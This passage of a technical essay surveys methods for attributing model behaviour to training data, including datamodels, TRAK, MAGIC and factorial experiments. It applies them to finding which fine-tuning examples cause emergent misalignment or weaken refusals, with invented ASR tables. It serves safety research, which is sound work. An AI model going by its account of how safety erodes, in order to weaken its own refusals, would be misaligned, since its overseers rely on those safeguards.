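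Sometimes a simple description is enough to identify the harmful examples. Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (2026), mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations, then removed half the data in different ways. The rate of emergent misalignment was 18.7% with all the data, 13.9% after random removal and 12.2% after removal by EK-FAC influence scores. Removing the examples picked by a judge model reduced the rate to zero. The bad advice was easy to recognise, so a method that reads the text had a large advantage.

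The same researchers then tried to remove seven ordinary habits that OLMo 3 shows after training on a mixture of instructions and reasoning, such as using bold text or telling people that their feelings are valid. For each habit, they used a judge, a probe, activations or gradients to find the 10% or 25% of examples that seemed most responsible, then removed those examples and trained again. For most habits, none of these methods worked better than removing random examples. Even deleting every bold marker from the training data didn't reduce the share of answers with bold text.

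Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned most of these habits and that almost any training as an assistant brings them out. Training on coding problems alone produced many of them. The examples that display a behaviour therefore aren't necessarily the ones that teach it, and removing a property from the data may not remove it from the model's answers.

Refusal was the main exception. Removing the examples that a judge or probe linked to refusal made the model refuse less. Training only on code didn't increase refusals, but adding a quarter of the full dataset, chosen for its link to refusal, brought them back. This is encouraging for tracing refusals to data, but it concerns how a model learns to refuse from examples of refusing. Harmless data that weaken refusals may contain no such recognisable group of examples.

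## Datamodels and factorial experiments

A datamodel is a regression that predicts a model's behaviour from which examples were in its training data. To fit one, a team trains models on many random subsets of a dataset and measures how each one behaves. Because it is fitted to the results of actual training runs, a datamodel gives more direct evidence about which examples matter than an influence score, which predicts the effect of training on different data. It also takes far more compute. To find out which property of the examples matters, the team needs a factorial experiment, in which it trains models on datasets with different combinations of several properties.

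### A regression on training subsets

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, developed the method for image classifiers. They trained 300,000 small networks, each on a random half of the 50,000 training photos in CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten classes. For each test photo they fitted

predicted behaviour = θ₀ + θ₁z₁ + θ₂z₂ + … + θ_d z_d

Here d is the number of training examples, z_i is 1 if example i was in the subset and 0 if it wasn't, and θ_i is the estimated effect of including it. If θ₀ is 10 and θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃ are 3, 0 and −2, a subset containing only examples 1 and 3 has a predicted value of 11.

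The fit minimises the squared prediction error plus a penalty on the size of the weights. The penalty sets many weights to exactly zero. Without it, a fit on all 300,000 runs predicted new results worse than a well-tuned penalised fit on 10,000. The penalty works best if only a few examples matter for each test photo. This may not hold for refusals, since thousands of ordinary examples could each weaken them slightly.

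The behaviour should be measured as a continuous number, because a yes-or-no result discards information. Ilyas and colleagues used the network's score for the correct label minus its highest score for a wrong one. For refusals, a natural equivalent is the log-probability of a refusing opening minus that of a compliant one. The same training runs can be reused for any number of behaviours, so a team could fit a separate datamodel for every harmful request.

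To test the datamodels, the team drew new random halves, trained 100 networks on each and averaged their outputs. The correlation between predicted and actual outputs was above 0.99. This figure is high partly because it pools all the test photos, and some are easier than others. But the relationship also held for individual photos.

Removing chosen examples from the full dataset is a harder test, because what remains is very different from a random half. The team removed between 10 and 1,280 photos, picked in several ways, and the predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.96. For a fifth of the test photos, the datamodels identified fewer than 40 training photos whose removal made the networks misclassify the test photo. The best alternative method needed more than 600.

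These networks took 17 seconds each to train, so training 300,000 of them took about 59 days of GPU time. At an hour each, 300,000 fine-tuning runs would take 34 years.

### Cheaper approximations

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, tried to get similar predictions from a handful of trained models. TRAK treats the model's output as a linear function of its weights near the end of training, so that each example's gradient acts like a list of input features. It compresses the gradients by random projection, then applies a standard formula for the effect of removing one example from a logistic regression:

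score of example i ≈ xᵀ(XᵀRX)⁻¹x_i × (1 − p_i)

Here x and x_i are the compressed gradients of the test example and training example i, and X stacks those of all the training examples. R is a diagonal matrix with entries p(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives each correct answer. An example that the model already predicts with near certainty therefore scores close to zero. (The full formula also has a denominator, which is close to 1 when no single example dominates.)

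Park and colleagues also proposed the linear datamodeling score, which is now the usual test. It is the rank correlation between the summed scores of the examples in each new subset and the behaviour of models trained on that subset. By this measure, TRAK matched datamodels on CIFAR-10 and on a small language classifier while using 100 to 1,000 times less compute.

It did much worse on a larger language model. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) fine-tuned Gemma-2B on three instruction collections, including Dolly, and predicted what its loss on test questions would be if a random 1% of the data were removed. TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than guessing, while MAGIC's own method reached an average rank correlation of 0.97. The test puts the older methods at a disadvantage because removing a random 1% changes very little, and because they aim to predict the average over seeds, while the test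 fixed the seed. EK-FAC can still pick out a harmful fifth of a dataset, as it did in the bad-advice experiments.

MAGIC gives each training example a weight w_i, normally 1, and differentiates the final behaviour with respect to these weights through every step of training. If g_i is the resulting gradient for example i, the prediction is

behaviour ≈ behaviour with all the data + Σ g_i × (w_i − 1)

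Setting w_i to 0 predicts the effect of removing the example. Unlike the influence function with an inverse Hessian, this method doesn't assume training has reached a minimum. But it is a linear approximation, and its predictions got worse as Ilyas and Engstrom removed more of the data, up to 20%.

Each target takes about three to five times as much compute as one training run, so thousands of targets require a lot of compute. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, show how much accuracy is lost by running fewer calculations than there are targets. They fine-tuned a 92-million-parameter language model and studied 500 targets. A separate calculation for each target gave a score of 0.995. The score fell to 0.545 with 100 calculations, each covering a different combination of targets, and to 0.393 with 50.

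A study of refusals might avoid this problem because it mostly needs one target. Chen and colleagues point out that a single calculation can cover any weighted sum of targets, such as a model's preference for opening with a refusal, averaged over several hundred harmful requests. Repeating the calculation for ten seeds would take about as much compute as 30 to 50 training runs and would estimate the effect of every example. I think this is the most promising way to get such estimates for refusals, but it requires a training procedure in which small changes to the example weights have smooth effects. Ilyas and Engstrom warn that finding one can take work.

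Recent work has also applied attribution to much larger models. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) scores Tulu 3 examples for OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion parameters, and *Bergson* (2026) is an open-source library that runs many of these methods across several machines. Checking the scores still requires training many models. Park and colleagues estimate that the prediction test needs 100 to 500. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) used 100 random subsets per dataset, with a model of only half a billion parameters.

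### Refusals and toxicity

Nobody seems to have fitted a datamodel to refusals yet. The gradient score from Hu and colleagues approximates how leaving out one example would change safety, but they say it is infeasible to measure that change by retraining.

Attribution studies of toxicity mostly test whether a score can find examples that people have already labelled unsafe. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, found that performance dropped substantially when the training data also contained safe answers resembling the unsafe ones. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* (2025) traces some failures to long answers, in which harmless tokens outweigh the few harmful ones. Neither result shows which ordinary examples weaken refusals, because those examples are not labelled unsafe.

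### What random inclusion separates

In existing datasets, examples come in bundles. A web forum supplies thousands of posts at once, so a model trained on one rude post has usually seen the others too. Random inclusion breaks this link. Whether one post is in a subset reveals almost nothing about whether another is, so the difference between

average ASR with the example − average ASR without it

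is an estimate of the example's causal effect, averaged over the random subsets. Ilyas and colleagues show that, with enough runs on random halves, a linear datamodel without the penalty gives the same answer up to a scaling factor.

Randomly choosing which examples to include doesn't separate properties that occur together in the same example. If every toxic answer in the dataset is also long, adding a toxic answer to a subset always adds a long one. The datamodel may correctly show that these answers weaken refusals, but not whether their toxicity or their length is responsible.

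A team might try to find out which properties matter by running a second regression that predicts each example's estimated effect from the length and toxicity of its answer. This is an observational study with examples as data points, so it needs overlap and suffers from confounding just as a comparison of whole datasets does. Its one advantage is that a large dataset may contain a few long clean answers or short toxic ones, which an average over the dataset would hide.

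### The number of training runs

Suppose each example is in a random half of m training runs, and the standard deviation between runs is σ. The standard error of the example's estimated effect is

SE = σ × √(1/(m/2) + 1/(m/2)) = 2σ/√m

The team needs m = (4σ/δ)² runs for an effect of size δ to equal two standard errors. If σ is 8.6 points, the standard deviation from the repeated runs on random Alpaca examples, an effect of 0.1 points requires about 118,000 runs. The effect of one ordinary example among thousands may be even smaller.

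Testing groups of examples is much more practical. If a team sorts the data by source or topic and includes each group in half the runs, it needs about 48 runs to detect a 5-point effect by the same standard. It can use those same runs to estimate the effects of 20 groups at once. The team can arrange the runs so that each group appears in 24 and each pair of groups appears together in 12, which keeps one group's effect from distorting the estimate of another's, provided the effects are additive.

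A true effect of exactly two standard errors would reach significance only about half the time. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 93 runs. Testing 20 groups at the 5% level would also produce about one false alarm on average.

Including a group also makes the dataset larger and the training longer. The team could replace each missing group with neutral examples, and the estimate would then be the group's effect relative to those examples. Mao and Du (2026), in *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment*, address the same constraint in pretraining, where raising one source's share of a fixed budget means lowering another's. They treat the shares as ingredients of a mixture and fit a regression that separates additive effects from interactions.

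### Redundant examples and small subsets

A linear datamodel assumes that an example has the same effect whatever else is in the subset. This assumption fails badly when examples are redundant. Suppose ten examples open with the same phrase, and any one of them raises ASR by 30 points, as much as all ten together. If each subset is a random half of the data, adding one of these examples changes the outcome only when the other nine are missing, which happens in about one in 512 subsets. Its average effect is therefore 30/512, or about 0.06 points, and the ten effects add up to about 0.6 points, even though including all ten examples raises ASR by 30.

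A random 5% of the bad career advice that Paulo and colleagues studied caused about as much misalignment as the whole dataset. Training runs on random halves of it would therefore give nearly the same result, and a datamodel fitted to those runs would probably assign each example almost no effect.

Smaller subsets make the effect of a single example easier to detect. If each of the ten examples is in only a tenth of the subsets, the other nine are all missing 39% of the time, and the average effect of one example rises to 11.6 points. Ilyas and colleagues therefore expect small subsets to work better when large groups of similar examples drive a prediction, and large subsets to work better when it depends on a few unusual ones. They fitted datamodels at several subset sizes.

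Small subsets have disadvantages too. Including an example in a tenth of the runs takes 2.8 times as many runs as including it in half of them, for the same standard error. Training on a tenth of the data also means fewer steps or more repetitions of each example, so an effect measured this way may not hold for the full dataset. The final check should be to remove the suspect group from the full dataset and retrain.

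Random subsets also make the usual prediction test too easy, because they rarely leave out every example of one kind, as a filter might. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) uses a harder test, retraining small models without groups of similar examples, usually 400 at a time.

Another option is to put interactions into the datamodel. With 24 groups, a regression that allows every possible interaction has 2²⁴ coefficients, or nearly 17 million. Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, reduce the number by writing the prediction as a sum of a few products:

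predicted behaviour = Σ_r Π_j (α_rj + β_rj z_j)

Each product has one factor for each group j, so a single product can represent an effect that appears only when several groups are present together. With 24 groups, five such products need only 240 coefficients.

On an artificial reasoning task designed to have strong interactions, the product version cut the normalised prediction error from 0.687 for a linear datamodel to 0.148, with 512 training runs for each. The gain was smaller when Heidari and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on subsets of facts about sport and music. The linear datamodel explained 58% of the variation in new results, the product version explained 67%, and a linear datamodel with all pairwise interactions added explained 57%. Interactions probably matter in fine-tuning, but the extra noise in a more flexible datamodel can cancel out the benefit of modelling them.

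### Eight datasets from three properties

A factorial experiment separates the effects of toxicity and length by creating the missing combinations. Suppose a team suspects that short answers, list layout and insulting wording cause a safety regression. It takes one set of questions and writes eight versions of the answers, one for each combination of short or long, list or prose, and insulting or polite. Each property is present in four of the eight datasets, and the properties vary independently. Askin and colleagues crossed topics with tasks in the same way, and used artificial sequences because such properties are hard to isolate in natural text.

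With four seeds per dataset, the experiment takes 32 runs. To estimate the effect of length, the team compares all 16 runs with short answers to all 16 with long ones:

SE = 8.6 × √(1/16 + 1/16) = 3.0 points

The same 32 runs give equally precise estimates for layout and wording. The alternative is to change one property at a time, with eight runs on a baseline dataset and eight on each of three altered versions. Each comparison then uses only 16 of the 32 runs, so its standard error is 4.3 points. Giving the baseline 11 runs and the altered versions 7 each lowers this only to about 4.2. Matching the factorial experiment's precision would take 64 runs.

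Even the factorial experiment can reliably detect only effects of about 8.5 points or more. To detect a 5-point effect, the team would need 12 seeds per dataset, or 96 runs. It would need fewer runs with a paired design, in which all eight versions within a repeat use the same questions and seed.

### An interaction between length and layout

The following average ASRs are invented:

| | Polite | Insulting |
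|---|---|---|
| Long prose | 10% | 14% |
| Short prose | 12% | 16% |
| Long list | 13% | 17% |
| Short list | 35% | 39% |

A team that starts from long, polite prose and changes one property at a time finds that ASR rises by 2 points for short answers, 3 for lists and 4 for insults, all smaller than the standard error of 4.3. The team would probably conclude that all three properties are fairly safe. By adding up the increases, it would predict an ASR of 19% for short, insulting lists, but the true figure is 39%.

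In the factorial experiment, short answers have an average ASR of 25.5% and long ones 13.5%, an effect of 12 points. The effect of lists is 13 points and that of insults is 4. But the effect of length depends on layout. Shortening the answers adds 2 points in prose and 22 in lists, so the 12-point average describes neither. The 20-point difference between these two effects is the interaction.

List formatting and short answers could plausibly interact to weaken safety, though nobody has demonstrated it. If training on answers that open with "1." disrupts how a model begins a refusal, the effect could be larger when the answers are short, because the opening then makes up more of the training signal. In that case, it would make sense to avoid short lists, but there would be little reason to avoid short answers or lists in general.

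Interactions are harder to detect than average effects. The standard error of the difference between 22 and 2 is 6.1 points, twice that of an average effect, so an interaction needs four times as many runs to reach the same precision. This 20-point difference is more than three standard errors, but an interaction of 10 points would often go undetected with 32 runs.

Some apparent interactions come from the percentage scale. If two properties each raise ASR from 10% to 60%, adding their effects predicts an impossible 110%. A combined ASR of 95% would fall 15 points short of that, which looks like an interaction. On the log-odds scale, which has no ceiling, the two effects add up almost exactly. Checking both scales helps identify such cases, and the interaction in the table appears on both.

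### Testing only some of the combinations

Each additional property doubles the number of datasets needed to test every combination, so five properties would need 32. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (Sengupta, 2026) tested five changes to a small language model's design and training using a balanced selection of 16 combinations, with two seeds each. One change, a gate on the attention layers, lowered the loss by 0.019 when added alone to the basic model, so a researcher testing one change at a time would have recommended it. Averaged over the selected combinations, however, it had almost no effect (+0.0018).

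Testing only some of the combinations makes some effects impossible to tell apart, because they rise and fall together across the ones chosen. Statisticians call this aliasing. In Sengupta's design, the average effect of each change is aliased with an interaction among the other four changes, which is probably small.

With only three properties, halving the design is much riskier. Suppose the team in the invented example tests four datasets: short polite prose (12%), long polite lists (13%), long insulting prose (14%) and short insulting lists (39%). Each property is present in two of them, so the design looks balanced. The apparent effect of insults is the average of 14 and 39 minus the average of 12 and 13, or 14 points. The true effect is 4 points, and the other 10 come from the interaction between length and layout. Running the other four combinations would correct the estimate, but running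 more seeds on these four would only make the team more confident in the wrong answer.

Repeated runs are still necessary for measuring noise. With one seed per combination, Sengupta had to estimate the noise from the spread of the effects, and this estimate was about six times the one from repeated runs. Smaller effects that had looked like chance turned out to be repeatable.

### Imperfect rewriting and other models

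A factorial design balances the labels on the datasets, but rewriting an answer to change one property may also change another. If the lists come out 20% shorter than the prose, the estimated effect of layout includes some effect of length, even though the design appears to separate them. Some combinations are also awkward to write. An insult takes up most of a five-word answer but a small part of a long one, so "insulting" means something different in each. The team should measure all three properties in the finished datasets before training, and put the original answers through the rewriter too.

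Datamodels and factorial experiments both describe the particular model that the team fine-tuned. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) argues that data influences models consistently across scale, but the bad-advice experiments found large disagreements between model families. Even models with the same design can differ. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) compared 150 one-billion-parameter models, covering 25 pretraining datasets, three pretraining seeds and two safety-training seeds. They correlated the rates at which different jailbreak prompts avoided a refusal for each pair of models. The average correlation was 0.984 when only the safety-training seed differed, 0.811 when the pretraining seed differed and 0.779 when the pretraining data differed.

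These correlations concern which prompts succeed, not how many, so an average over many requests may be more stable. But they suggest that repeating a fine-tuning experiment with new seeds on one released model misses an important source of variation. With 32 runs, a team could train all eight datasets once on each of four models instead of four times on one. If the noise is similar in each model, the average effects would still have standard errors of 3.0 points. The separate estimates for each model would have standard errors of 6.1 points, so they could reveal only large disagreements between models.
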